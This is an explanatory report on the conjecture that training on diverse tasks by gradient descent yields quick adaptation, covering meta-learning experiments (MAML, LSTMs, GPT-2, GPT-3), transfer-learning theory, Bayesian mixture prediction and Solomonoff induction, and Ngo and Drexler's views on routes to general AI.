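# Does training on diverse tasks by gradient descent produce general reasoning and quick adaptation?

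## The conjecture, its terms and its history

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, and training is the search for weights that make its outputs correct. Most networks learn one task from data about that task. A long-standing conjecture holds that a network trained on enough different tasks will develop a broader ability to reason, which lets it learn new tasks quickly. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described the idea in 2020 in his *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of research. He wrote that he had long heard people "quietly hypothesizing" that with enough diversity of tasks, regular gradient descent could produce "general reasoning abilities allowing for quick adaptation to new tasks". He was writing about OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and he called its results a powerful demonstration of the hypothesis.

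Gradient descent is the standard way to train a network. A program measures the error on some training data, works out which direction to change each weight to lower that error, changes every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this many thousands or millions of times. The word "regular" in Shah's sentence matters because regular gradient descent rewards only correct outputs on the training tasks, so if the network becomes adaptable, it does so as a by-product.

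A task is a rule linking inputs to correct outputs, or an environment with a goal, that a researcher can sample and test separately from others. Translating English into French is a task, and so is making a simulated robot run forwards. Task diversity means how many different tasks the training data contains and how much they differ. Training data can contain many tasks that differ little, such as fitting a thousand straight lines. Researchers count tasks in different ways, so it is hard to interpret the word "diverse" without knowing what they counted. "General reasoning" is the vaguest term in the conjecture, and there is no agreed test for it. Experiments can instead measure adaptation, which is how well the network does on a new task after seeing a little data from it.

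### Sine waves as an example

A small problem from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) illustrates the remaining terms. Each task is a single sine wave with its own height, between 0.1 and 5.0, and its own sideways shift, between 0 and π. Given a position x between −5 and 5, the network has to return the wave's value at that point. Together, these waves form a task family, the set of tasks that one recipe generates. A new task is a wave with a height and shift that the network was not trained on, and the network has to work out the rest of the wave from perhaps five or ten points.

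Learning here happens in two loops. The outer loop is training, which changes the weights slowly over many waves. The inner loop is faster and adapts the system to one wave from its few points. Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", is training over many tasks so that the system adapts to a new one from little data.

The inner loop can be either fine-tuning or in-context learning. With fine-tuning, the researcher runs further gradient descent on the five points, which changes the weights. With in-context learning, the network receives the five points and the new x as input and produces its answer with its weights fixed. Its information about this particular wave exists only in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, and is lost when the input is removed. With language models, people label such tests by the number of worked examples in the input, as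 zero-shot (none), one-shot (one) or few-shot (several).

### Building the inner loop into training

Finn and colleagues took the fine-tuning route, and they did not leave adaptability to chance. Their method, MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), searches for starting weights from which a few gradient steps go a long way. Write θ for the weights and $L_i(\theta)$ for the error on task i. One step of gradient descent on that task, with step size α, gives the adapted weights

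$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

Ordinary training on all the tasks together would choose θ to minimise $\sum_i L_i(\theta)$, the error before any adaptation. MAML chooses θ to minimise

$$\sum_i L_i(\theta'_i)$$

which is the error after adaptation, measured on fresh data from the same task. In each round of training the program draws a batch of tasks, takes a trial step on each using a few examples, checks the adapted weights on further examples, and then alters the original θ so that those checks would have gone better.

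This made a large difference on the sine waves. After fine-tuning on five points, the MAML network traced the new wave well, and it could still predict the other half of the range when all the points lay in one half. A second network, trained in the ordinary way on the same family and then fine-tuned on the same points, overfitted badly. This happened because its only input is x, and the right answer at a given x differs from wave to wave, so the best it can do in training is to output the average. If the heights and shifts come from uniform distributions, the average is a wave about 1.6 high with one fixed shift, which fits almost none of the individual tasks.

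This is a weak counterexample to the conjecture. Regular gradient descent on an unlimited supply of tasks did not produce quick adaptation, but the tasks differed only in height and shift, and the ordinary network had no input for examples of the current wave, so it could not learn in context.

MAML also did well on harder problems. In one test, the network had to sort photographs into five unfamiliar categories after seeing one picture of each. Guessing would give 20% accuracy, a fine-tuning baseline reached 28.9%, and MAML reached 48.7%. Simulated robots trained with MAML adjusted to a new running direction or speed after one gradient step, while ordinary pretraining was sometimes a worse starting point than random weights.

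### Networks that learn with their weights fixed

The goal is three decades older than MAML. In a 1987 diploma thesis in Munich, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed evolving learning methods through a process that would itself evolve, with further levels above it. By 1998 there was enough work on the subject for Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt to edit a volume called *Learning to Learn*. Many early attempts with neural networks used evolutionary search, which needs so much computation that it limited them to networks with few weights.

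*Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent* (Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, 2001) replaced the evolutionary search with gradient descent. It used recurrent networks, which pass their activations from one time step to the next and so have a memory. Earlier work had shown that such a network can run a learning procedure in its activations, without changing its weights. A recurrent network with random weights is therefore already a learning machine, though a very poor one, and gradient descent on the weights can improve the procedure it runs.

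Most of the design was in the training data. Each training sequence came from one function. At every step the network received the function's two arguments and the correct answer to the previous step, and it had to output the current answer. (Had it received the current answer, it could have copied it.) Errors counted from the first step, so training favoured networks that worked out the function quickly. In a companion paper, *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) attributed the whole difference between ordinary learning and meta-learning to the training data. The training algorithm is the same, but the training set for meta-learning must contain examples from many functions instead of one.

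Their hardest family was the quadratic functions of two variables,

$$a x_1^2 + b x_2^2 + c x_1 x_2 + d x_1 + e x_2 + f$$

with the six coefficients drawn at random between −1 and 1. The network had 5,373 weights and trained on 128 sequences, going through them 25,000 times. Afterwards, with its weights frozen, it could learn a new quadratic from about 35 examples (the companion paper's abstract gives 30). Its mean squared error was 0.00068 on test sequences against 0.00061 on the training sequences, so it had not merely memorised the functions it trained on. Hochreiter and colleagues knew of no iterative learning algorithm that performed comparably. There is a tougher yardstick, however. Someone who knows the formula can recover all six coefficients from six well-placed points by solving linear equations, and by that standard 35 examples is slow.

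The length of the training sequences in the outer loop also affected how quickly the inner loop learned. On a simpler family of smooth functions with three parameters, the network needed about 10 examples to learn each function if it had trained on sequences of 64 examples, and about 50 if it had trained on sequences of 1,000. Early errors matter less in a long sequence, so there is less pressure to learn quickly.

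The choice of network mattered even more. The simplest problem used the Boolean functions of two inputs, except the two hardest. Two older kinds of recurrent network failed on it after as many as 40,000 passes through the data. Only the long short-term memory network (LSTM), whose memory cells hold information over many steps, succeeded, after 1,000 passes.

Younger and colleagues also looked at what the memory cells stored. The network trained on all sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs had given each function its own binary code, spread over four neurons. Such a network uses the examples in a sequence to identify which of the sixteen functions produced them. This is task recognition, as opposed to task learning, in which a network uses the examples to acquire a rule it did not already have. The network for the three-parameter functions is harder to classify. It stored three continuous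 values, so it could represent a function that was not in its training data, but only because training had already supplied the form that every function in the family shares.

### Text as a supply of tasks

Others applied the recurrent design to reinforcement learning in 2016, but the step that led to Shah's remark came from work on language. Hochreiter and colleagues could generate as many quadratics as they liked, but nobody had a comparable generator for tasks as different as translation and arithmetic. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-2, reported that the two most ambitious efforts at multi-task training in language had used 10 and 17 pairs of a dataset and a training objective. In meta-learning each such pair amounts to one training example, and machine-learning systems usually need hundreds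 or thousands of examples to generalise, so building datasets by hand was not going to produce enough.

Radford and colleagues proposed that ordinary text already contains the tasks. A web page that quotes a French sentence and then gives its meaning in English demonstrates translation. A network trained only to predict the next word will predict such a passage better if it can infer which task the passage demonstrates and then perform it. In their notation, a system for one task models p(output | input), while a general system has to model p(output | input, task). In text, the description of the task can be part of the same sequence as the input. They also argued that, because predicting a task's correct output is part of predicting the whole sequence, weights that were perfect for the whole sequence would also be perfect for the task. They acknowledged that training might not get near such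 weights in practice, and in their preliminary experiments learning this way was much slower than with explicit supervision.

GPT-2 had neither an objective that rewarded adaptation, as MAML did, nor training sequences that researchers built one function at a time, as in the 2001 experiments. Its largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, learned to predict the text of about 8 million web pages. OpenAI collected these pages by following links that users of the discussion site Reddit had rated well.

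The results were uneven. Without further training, GPT-2 set new records on seven of eight standard tests of text prediction. It scored 55 on a test of questions about a passage, where humans score about 89. That matched or beat three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 examples of the task. Its translations from French scored 11.5 on the usual scale, against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without parallel texts, and its summaries of news articles scored barely better than three sentences picked at random. But the summaries scored 6.4 points lower when researchers removed the cue "TL;DR:" after the article, which is decent evidence that a few characters of text can make the model perform a particular task.

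Radford and colleagues called all of these tests zero-shot because the weights did not change. But for translation and factual questions they put example pairs in the input, so those tests would now be called few-shot. A more serious limit for the conjecture is that all four models trained on the same collection of pages, so the experiment varied the size of the network but not the diversity of the tasks.

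### Two routes to general AI

The conjecture also bears on how general AI might arrive. In 2020 Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, described two routes. On the task-based route, developers optimise a system for each task, much as people had to devise each application of electricity separately. Developers built the agents that mastered Go and StarCraft this way. On the generalisation-based route, a system handles new tasks with little or no specific training because it reuses what it learned elsewhere. Ngo's examples were GPT-2, GPT-3 and humans. He treated the two routes as ends of a spectrum, partly because the division into tasks is somewhat arbitrary. For example, AlphaZero trained against itself and then played humans, which could be described as one task or two.

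Ngo expected the task-based approach to work well where data is plentiful, certainly for self-driving cars and possibly for most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics. Running a company offers much less data. The right decision depends on the industry, the firm's culture, its competitors and its government, which no simulation fully captures, and there are too few chief executives to provide as many examples as reinforcement learning usually needs. Ngo thought AI would learn to do such jobs by training on other tasks with abundant data and then adapting. If he is right, a shortage of data about a job protects it from automation much less than it seems to, and forecasters who wait for a dataset on each job will predict its automation too late.

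The engineer Eric Drexler made the case for the task-based route in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform bounded tasks and one of the services is the development of new services. When an unfamiliar task comes up, the development process produces a system for it. Generality then belongs to the process as a whole, and no single network has to adapt on its own. Drexler summarized this in his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), as "Automated service development is general intelligence". He also held that the ability to learn and the ability to perform are separable, and that combining well-focused competencies is the best way to build broad ones.

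Ngo had responded the same month, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), that the ideas were important but that he doubted many of the conclusions. The conjecture alone cannot settle their disagreement. Drexler argued that any technology that could produce a general agent could equally well be used to build services. A network that adapts quickly to anything would therefore show that developers can do without specialised systems, but not whether they would want to. Four years later, Drexler judged that his model still fitted AI development quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated.

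### Four claims in one sentence

Shah's formulation combines at least four claims, any one of which could be false while the others are true. It is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for all.

The causal claim is that task diversity produces adaptability. Larger training runs tend to combine more tasks, more data and bigger networks, so a large model's adaptability is poor evidence on its own that task diversity caused it. A proper test holds the network and the total amount of data fixed and varies only the tasks. The claim would be weakened if networks trained on few tasks adapted to new ones as well as networks trained on many, or if the adaptability came from some other feature of the data, such as placing examples of one task next to each other. Neither Hochreiter and colleagues nor Finn and colleagues ran this test.

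The next claim, *sufficiency*, is that regular gradient descent is enough, without an objective like MAML's. This could be false even if diversity is essential, because plain training might find a separate solution for each task, or a useless average as it did with the sine waves. Evidence against it would be a network that can take examples in its input, trains in the ordinary way on a wide range of tasks and still does not adapt, when an explicit inner loop on the same tasks would have worked. In the LSTM experiments, gradient descent trained several networks on the same functions and most learned nothing useful, so the claim can only be that gradient descent suffices in a suitable network.

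*Speed* is naturally measured against a network that starts from random weights. If the trained network needs as many examples of the new task as the untrained one, its adaptation is not quick. Performance may also jump after one or two examples only because they identify which familiar task to perform. The network would then have recognized a task quickly without learning a new rule, which is not enough to satisfy the conjecture.

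The last claim concerns *reach*, and it depends on what counts as a new task. A sine wave of unfamiliar height within the training range is new in one sense. A square wave, or a sine wave 20 units high, is out of distribution, meaning that it comes from a source the training data did not sample. Finn and colleagues drew their test waves from the same distribution as their training waves, and Hochreiter and colleagues tested on functions from the family they had trained on, so neither success is evidence about reach. It would count against the claim if a network adapted well to held-out members of its training family but did no better than a fresh learner just outside it. This is hard to check with web text, since nobody can list the tasks that 8 million pages contain, and a puzzle that looks new to the experimenter may have close relatives among them. Ngo's argument about chief executives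 depends on this claim more than on any of the others, because a network that adapts quickly only within families for which data is already plentiful would be of little help in running a company.

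## What learning theory says about training on many tasks

We need experiments to find out whether the four claims hold for a given network, but theory can show what would have to be true for them to hold. Theorists have approached this in two ways. One is to assume that all the tasks depend on the same few features of the input, so that a network that has learned those features has little left to learn about a new task. The other is to treat training as practice at predicting when the task is unknown, and to work out what the best possible predictor would do. Jonathan Baxter presented early versions of both in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (1998), a chapter in Thrun and Pratt's volume.

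### Tasks that share features

Baxter developed the shared-feature approach in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000). A learner needs a set of candidate rules that is large enough to contain a good one and small enough that the learner can find it with a modest amount of data. Usually an expert restricts the set, for example by choosing which features of the input to use. Baxter asked when a learner could instead learn the restriction from other tasks. He assumed that the training tasks and the new tasks are drawn from the same probability distribution, which he called the "environment". In one of his examples, each task is to tell one handwritten character from all the others, and a step that corrects small rotations and shifts would help with every character.

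Suppose a network computes r features using W weights, and each task needs only its own way of weighting those features. Baxter proved that, for a fixed accuracy, the number of examples that suffices for each of t training tasks grows in proportion to

$$r + \frac{W}{t}$$

A single task's examples have to determine all W feature weights. When many tasks are trained together, all their examples help determine those weights, so the number of examples needed per task falls towards r. A new task from the same environment then needs examples in proportion to r, because only its output weights remain to be fitted.

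However, the number of tasks t must grow in proportion to W, so a network with a million feature weights would need something like a million training tasks. This is an upper bound on the number needed, and fewer may be enough in practice. The guarantee also covers only the average over the environment. If the learned features allow an average error of 1%, at most a tenth of tasks can be left with an error of 10% or more, but the theorem gives no way to tell which ones.

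Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, dropped the random environment and required the training tasks to be diverse, in a sense they defined. In their model a function h turns the input into features, and a separate function for each task turns the features into an output. The learner fits h and all the task functions together, using n examples from each of t tasks. It then freezes h and fits one more function to m examples of a new task. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its error on the new task exceeds the best possible error by at most

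$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{H})+t\,C(\mathcal{F})}{nt}}+\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{F})}{m}}$$

Here $C(\mathcal{H})$ is the complexity of the set of possible feature functions and $C(\mathcal{F})$ is that of the set of possible task functions. Each complexity is roughly how many numbers must be estimated from the data. The left term is the error from imperfect features, and the right term is the error from having only m examples of the new task. With enough training data, the left term vanishes, and the new task needs only enough examples to fit its own simple function.

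Imperfect features add some error on the average training task and possibly more on the worst new task. Tripuraneni and colleagues call the training tasks diverse, with diversity ν, if the error added on the worst new task is at most the average error added on the training tasks divided by ν, plus a small allowance. When ν is tiny, features can work very well on the training tasks and still be useless on a new one.

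In a simple example, there are two features, and each task uses one of them with a coefficient of 1. If half the training tasks use each feature, ν is 0.5 times a constant. If 99% use the first feature, ν falls to 0.01 times the same constant, which makes the left term 50 times larger, and offsetting that takes 2,500 times as much training data. If no training tasks use the second feature, ν is zero and there is no guarantee, even with a million tasks, because the training data contains no information about that feature.

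The theorem for yes-or-no questions with linear features shows how much less data a new task can need once the features have been learned. Suppose there are 10,000 input variables and 10 features. Ignoring constants, the right-hand term is $\sqrt{10/m}$, while learning the new task from scratch gives $\sqrt{10{,}000/m}$. Bringing the error down to 0.1 therefore takes about 1,000 examples with the features and about a million without them. But learning the features in the outer loop takes far more data. Even if the training tasks are spread as evenly as possible over the ten features, the same theorem requires about 100,000 tasks with 100,000 examples each to bring both parts of its left-hand term down to 0.1. That is ten billion examples, so learning the features first would reduce the total number of examples only after about 10,000 new tasks. The bound is probably pessimistic, but it shows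 how quick adaptation can depend on a large amount of earlier training.

Several of the assumptions don't match the setting of the conjecture. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the learner finds the exact minimum of its training error, that it can represent the true features, and that the inputs for every task come from the same distribution, which is false when one task uses French sentences and another uses arithmetic problems. The learner also has to know which task each example belongs to, so that it can fit a separate function to each task.

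*Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) applied a similar definition of diversity to in-context learning. In its experiments, transfer could work with fairly few training tasks, and it worked better when the new task was closer to them.

### Predicting when the task is unknown

The theory of prediction over a mixture of tasks needs no task labels. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used it to explain how networks like the LSTMs of 2001 adapt with their weights fixed. In each round of training, a program draws a task at random, resets the network's memory and generates a sequence from the task. The network predicts each item from the items before it. Its penalty is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the item that came next.

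Write $w_i$ for the probability of drawing task i, $P_i(s)$ for the probability that task i produces the sequence s, and $\pi(s)$ for the probability that the predictor gives to s, which is the product of its probabilities for the successive items. The expected loss is

$$\sum_i w_i \sum_s P_i(s)\,[-\ln \pi(s)] = -\sum_s P(s)\ln \pi(s), \qquad P(s)=\sum_i w_i P_i(s)$$

The separate tasks have disappeared from the right-hand side, and only their weighted mixture P is left. The expression can be split into two parts:

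$$-\sum_s P(s)\ln P(s) \;+\; \sum_s P(s)\ln\frac{P(s)}{\pi(s)}$$

The left part does not depend on the predictor. The right part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when π equals P, so the predictor with the lowest expected loss is the mixture P.

This sounds like the useless average from the sine waves, but it behaves differently because the predictor has access to the past. Let x be the items so far and y the next one. Dividing the mixture's probability for x followed by y by its probability for x gives

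$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_i P(i\mid x)\,P_i(y\mid x), \qquad P(i\mid x)=\frac{w_i P_i(x)}{\sum_j w_j P_j(x)}$$

The formula for $P(i\mid x)$ is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that task i is the current one after seeing x. The best predictor thus averages the predictions for the individual tasks, giving more weight to tasks that fit the data so far. Statisticians call this average the Bayesian posterior predictive.

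For example, suppose one coin lands heads 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the program picks between them at random. The best prediction for the first toss is a 50% chance of heads. After one head it rises to 82%, and after two to 89%. The weights have not changed, and the loss did not reward adaptation as such. If ordinary training finds the minimum of the loss, and the network can take in past examples, the network will adapt in this way. This is the best theoretical support for the sufficiency claim.

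### How much a wider range of tasks costs

The same formula limits how much the predictor loses by not knowing the task in advance. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

$$P(s) \ge w_i P_i(s)$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\ln P(s) \le -\ln P_i(s) + \ln\frac{1}{w_i}$$

The term $-\ln P_i(s)$ is the loss of a predictor that was given the task at the start. So the total extra loss on a task with probability w is at most ln(1/w) for a sequence of any length. Ortega and colleagues state the result as the average extra loss per item, which shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t items.

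With 1,000 equally likely tasks, w is 1/1,000 and the extra loss is at most about 10 bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. One bit is the loss from giving a probability of one half to what happened. If every example rules out half of the remaining tasks, ten examples are enough to find the right one. With a million tasks, the limit is about 20 bits. Doubling the number of tasks adds only one bit, so a predictor can cover a far wider range of tasks and still learn each one almost as quickly. The bound gives no guarantee for a task with zero probability in training, because ln(1/w) is then infinite.

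Later theory for transformers has the same form. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes an error bound of log(N)/τ for a mixture with N components and an input of length τ.

### A test on trained networks

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether real networks come close to this ideal. They used 14 task families whose exact Bayesian solution is known. Ten were prediction problems, such as guessing the next toss of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts and must balance trying both against using the one that seems better. Each sequence lasted 20 steps. They trained ten LSTM networks on each family, and the results were "virtually indistinguishable" from the Bayesian solution.

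Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' internal states with those of the Bayesian predictor, which for a coin only has to store the number of heads and tails. They could translate the networks' states into the predictor's accurately, but the reverse translation was less accurate. They suspected that the networks stored more than they needed to, for example by ending up in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads.

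This is strong evidence that gradient descent can find the Bayesian solution when the solution is simple. But the task families were small, and the test tasks came from the same distributions as the training tasks, so the experiment did not test whether the result extends to tasks from other distributions. Mikulik and colleagues wrote that in more complex cases the network may be unable to represent the best solution, or training may fail to find it.

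### Text as a mixture of documents

Nobody sorts web text into tasks or resets a language model's memory at the start of each one, but Ortega and colleagues argued that this may not matter. A learner with a finite number of memory states that reads an endless stream must return to some state repeatedly, and the stretches between returns can serve as sequences from separate tasks. They added that it is hard to control what such a learner will learn.

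Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave a more detailed account for language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assumed that every training document has a hidden "concept" that governs how it proceeds. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A language model has to infer the concept from the opening sentences to predict the rest of the document well. When it later receives the input "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", it can infer the same concept and answer "Polish".

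This input does not look like a biography. Real biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join between examples is misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues modelled documents with hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random from word to word and determines which words are likely. They compared how well each wrong concept explains the examples with how well the right one does. Each example adds evidence for the right concept, and each join adds an error of limited size. If the evidence is larger than the error for every wrong concept, the probability of the wrong concepts shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, and the prediction becomes the best possible. Longer examples help because they add more evidence without increasing the error at the join.

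They then built a small artificial dataset of this kind, and both transformers and LSTMs trained on it learned in context. This ability depended on the hidden concepts in the data. The result supports the idea that the structure of training data can produce in-context learning, though the important property here was consistency within each document, which is different from the number of tasks.

The proof assumes that the model fits the training distribution exactly and that the concept behind the examples was in the training family. In this report's terms, it is a theory of task recognition. It also leaves out an important factor other than training loss, because larger models did better in context than smaller ones with the same loss.

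There is also evidence against the Bayesian account of large language models. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work from the same year which found that these models violate the martingale property. Under this property, when the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner's expected prediction after the next example must equal its current prediction. The violation is a problem for the claim that language models perform exact Bayesian inference about a task from a list of examples, but less so for the view that they approximate a mixture over documents, since order does carry information in ordinary text.

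### Random programs as tasks

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) widened the range of tasks to its limit by using random computer programs as tasks. They fed random bits to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and trained networks to predict the output. A particular program of length ℓ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so a given short program is much more likely than a given long one. The ideal predictor for this data is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It uses every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones.

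The limit on extra loss applies here too. If the shortest program for a data source has K bits, the source's prior probability w is at least $2^{-K}$, so the limit, ln(1/w), is at most K ln 2. Grau-Moya and colleagues quote the same limit for the total squared error of Solomonoff induction. If the program involves no chance, the predictor makes fewer than K mistakes and is always right after the last one. Every computable source has a positive prior probability, so the problem of reach does not arise in this ideal case.

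No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, since there are infinitely many programs and some never stop. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore limited the programs' length, running time and output. They proved that a network trained on this output would approach Solomonoff induction as the limits grew, if the network could represent the solution and training could find it. They call both assumptions unrealistic.

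Their experiments used standard transformers and LSTMs. Larger networks did better, and large transformers trained on program outputs transferred to other kinds of sequence. In a separate test on simpler sequences, where the next symbol depends on a varying number of previous ones, the largest transformers and LSTMs matched the known optimal predictor. The transfer result is encouraging for the conjecture because the training data was not designed around the test tasks. But all of these tasks involve predicting symbols, which is far from general reasoning.

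### From the best predictor to a trained network

Most of these results describe the best predictor for a distribution of tasks, which gradient descent may not find. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) says that some setting of the weights must represent this predictor and that training must converge to it. The paper calls it "far from clear" that networks with memory meet these conditions. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states its result under the same conditions. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training reaches the minimum, and point out that in the worst case the number of different histories a network must distinguish grows exponentially with sequence length. Of the recurrent networks that Hochreiter and colleagues tried, only the LSTM learned, although the theory applied equally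 to all of them.

The derivation above uses the expected loss, as if training drew new tasks forever, but real training sets are finite. On a finite set, the predictor with the lowest possible loss has memorised the data. It assigns each training sequence a probability equal to its observed frequency and every other sequence a probability of zero, so it fails completely on new tasks. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that with finite data, generalisation depends on the network's biases. A network that adapts to new tasks after limited training has therefore succeeded partly because it did not minimise its training loss perfectly. Trained transformers sometimes depart from the Bayesian optimum for their training tasks, and the theory does not determine whether this will help or hurt on a new task.

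Both approaches also require new tasks to share something with old ones. For shared features this is an explicit assumption. For mixtures, the requirement can be relaxed a little. If a new task is not in the mixture but resembles task j, the argument that gave ln(1/w) now limits the expected extra loss to

$$\ln\frac{1}{w_j} + D$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the new task to task j over the whole sequence. A close relative in the training data is thus nearly as good as the task itself. For a distant one, D usually keeps growing as the sequence gets longer, and the guarantee soon becomes worthless. Ortega and colleagues list generalisation out of distribution as an open problem, and in 2019 they knew of no adequate formal language for describing the structure of tasks.

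### Can any learner adapt to arbitrary tasks?

A broader objection comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learner beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible tasks. Suppose, for example, that all sequences of T zeros and ones are equally likely. After any given beginning, as many sequences continue with a zero as with a one. The earlier digits therefore give no information about the next digit, and every method of prediction is right half the time.

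In the mixture theory, each of these $2^T$ sequences counts as a task with probability $2^{-T}$. The extra loss is then at most T bits, or one bit per item, which is what a predictor loses by guessing. Baxter noted the corresponding problem for features. If the learner must keep every possible function as a candidate, it cannot learn a useful restriction from other tasks.

A wider range of tasks therefore helps only as long as the tasks share something the network can learn, which rules out reading the conjecture as a claim that more diversity is always better. If Hochreiter and colleagues had used functions that assign a random value to every point instead of quadratics, training on any number of them would have taught the network nothing about the next one.

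The usual reply is that real tasks are not arbitrary. Ortega and colleagues give the example of the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. The next number could be 29, because the formula $t^4-10t^3+35t^2-49t+24$ produces all five numbers, but almost everyone expects 5. Solomonoff's weighting makes this preference for simple rules precise. It favors only a small share of sequences, because there are few short programs. Fewer than one in a thousand sequences of a given length can come from a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. The no-free-lunch average is therefore mostly over sequences with no pattern, which nobody would ask a machine to predict.

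This reply is convincing but limited. People learn unfamiliar jobs, which they could not do if the tasks they met were arbitrary, so the theorems do not rule out the conjecture. But the reply is a claim about the world, and it does not show that a particular training set contains the structure a particular new task needs. Simplicity also depends on the language in which the programs are written, because a rule that is short in one language can be long in another. For a network, the equivalent of that language comes from its design and training data.

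## The GPT-3 experiments and what follows from them

Theory describes the best possible predictor, but it doesn't show whether ordinary training on real text produces anything close to it. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported the largest test of this up to that time, using GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2. They reasoned that a language model absorbs many tasks from its training text, so its in-context learning might improve as the model gets bigger. Later models have overtaken GPT-3's scores, but the dispute over what those scores proved is still worth following because the same questions come up with every model that learns from web text.

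### Eight models and one body of text

Brown and colleagues trained eight networks of nearly identical design. The smallest had 125 million weights and the largest, GPT-3 itself, had 175 billion. Each processed 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. About 60% of this text came from a quality-filtered version of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Another 22% came from an enlarged version of GPT-2's collection of linked pages, and the rest came from books and the English Wikipedia. They trained the networks only to predict the next token.

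All the tests measured in-context learning. The prompt, or input text, could hold 2,048 tokens, which usually left room for 10 to 100 worked examples. The researchers repeated the tests with one example and with none, in which case the model usually had only a short instruction to guide it. The experiment varied the size of the network and the number of examples in the prompt, but not the tasks in the training data.

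### Larger models gain more from examples

Across 42 benchmarks, average few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy did. Brown and colleagues suggested that this may mean larger models are better meta-learners. On SuperGLUE, a standard collection of eight language tests, the average zero-shot score rose from 40.6 for the smallest model to 58.2 for the largest, and the average with 32 examples per task rose from 50.2 to 73.2. The gap between the two grew from 9.6 points to 15.

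Much of that gap has little to do with learning a task. In WiC, one of the eight tests, the task is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gives 50%. With no examples, every model scored exactly zero, which suggests that the answers were in the wrong form. One example raised GPT-3 to 48.6%, still no better than guessing. The example seems to have shown the model how to answer but nothing about word meanings. WiC accounts for almost 7 of the gap's 15 points. However, the gap on the other seven tests still grows from about 4 points to about 9.

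Translation is a clearer case of a large gain without new learning. When translating Romanian into English, GPT-3 scored 19.9 on BLEU, the usual scale, with no examples, 38.6 with one and 39.5 with 64. The best supervised system, which had trained on hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs, scored 39.9. One sentence pair is too little to learn Romanian from, so GPT-3 must have acquired the ability in training, and the example only got it to use that ability. Task recognition can therefore nearly double a score, so a steep rise from zero-shot to few-shot is not in itself a sign of task learning.

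### Arithmetic

Brown and colleagues also made up tasks of their own to test quick adaptation. For arithmetic, they generated 2,000 random problems of each of ten types, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and counted only exact answers. GPT-3 got these percentages right:

| Problem type | No examples | One example | Fifty examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 58.0 | 86.4 | 98.9 |
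| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 48.3 | 78.7 | 94.2 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Four-digit subtraction | 7.5 | 14.0 | 26.8 |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Five-digit subtraction | 0.8 | 3.8 | 9.9 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Two operations on one-digit numbers | 9.8 | 14.3 | 21.3 |

Smaller models did much worse. The second largest, with 13 billion weights, got 55.5% of two-digit additions right with fifty examples, and no smaller model got more than 12%.

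To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, the researchers searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. For subtraction, they found 2 out of 2,000. They also noticed that wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which looks more like a mistake in calculation than a failure to recall an answer.

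The search could have missed sums in other forms, such as columns of figures or tables. But finding 17 matches for 2,000 problems implies that the training text contained about 8,500 of the million possible three-digit additions in the two forms searched. GPT-3 would have needed nearly a hundred times as many to reach 80% by lookup alone, so memorisation of whole sums is a poor explanation for its accuracy.

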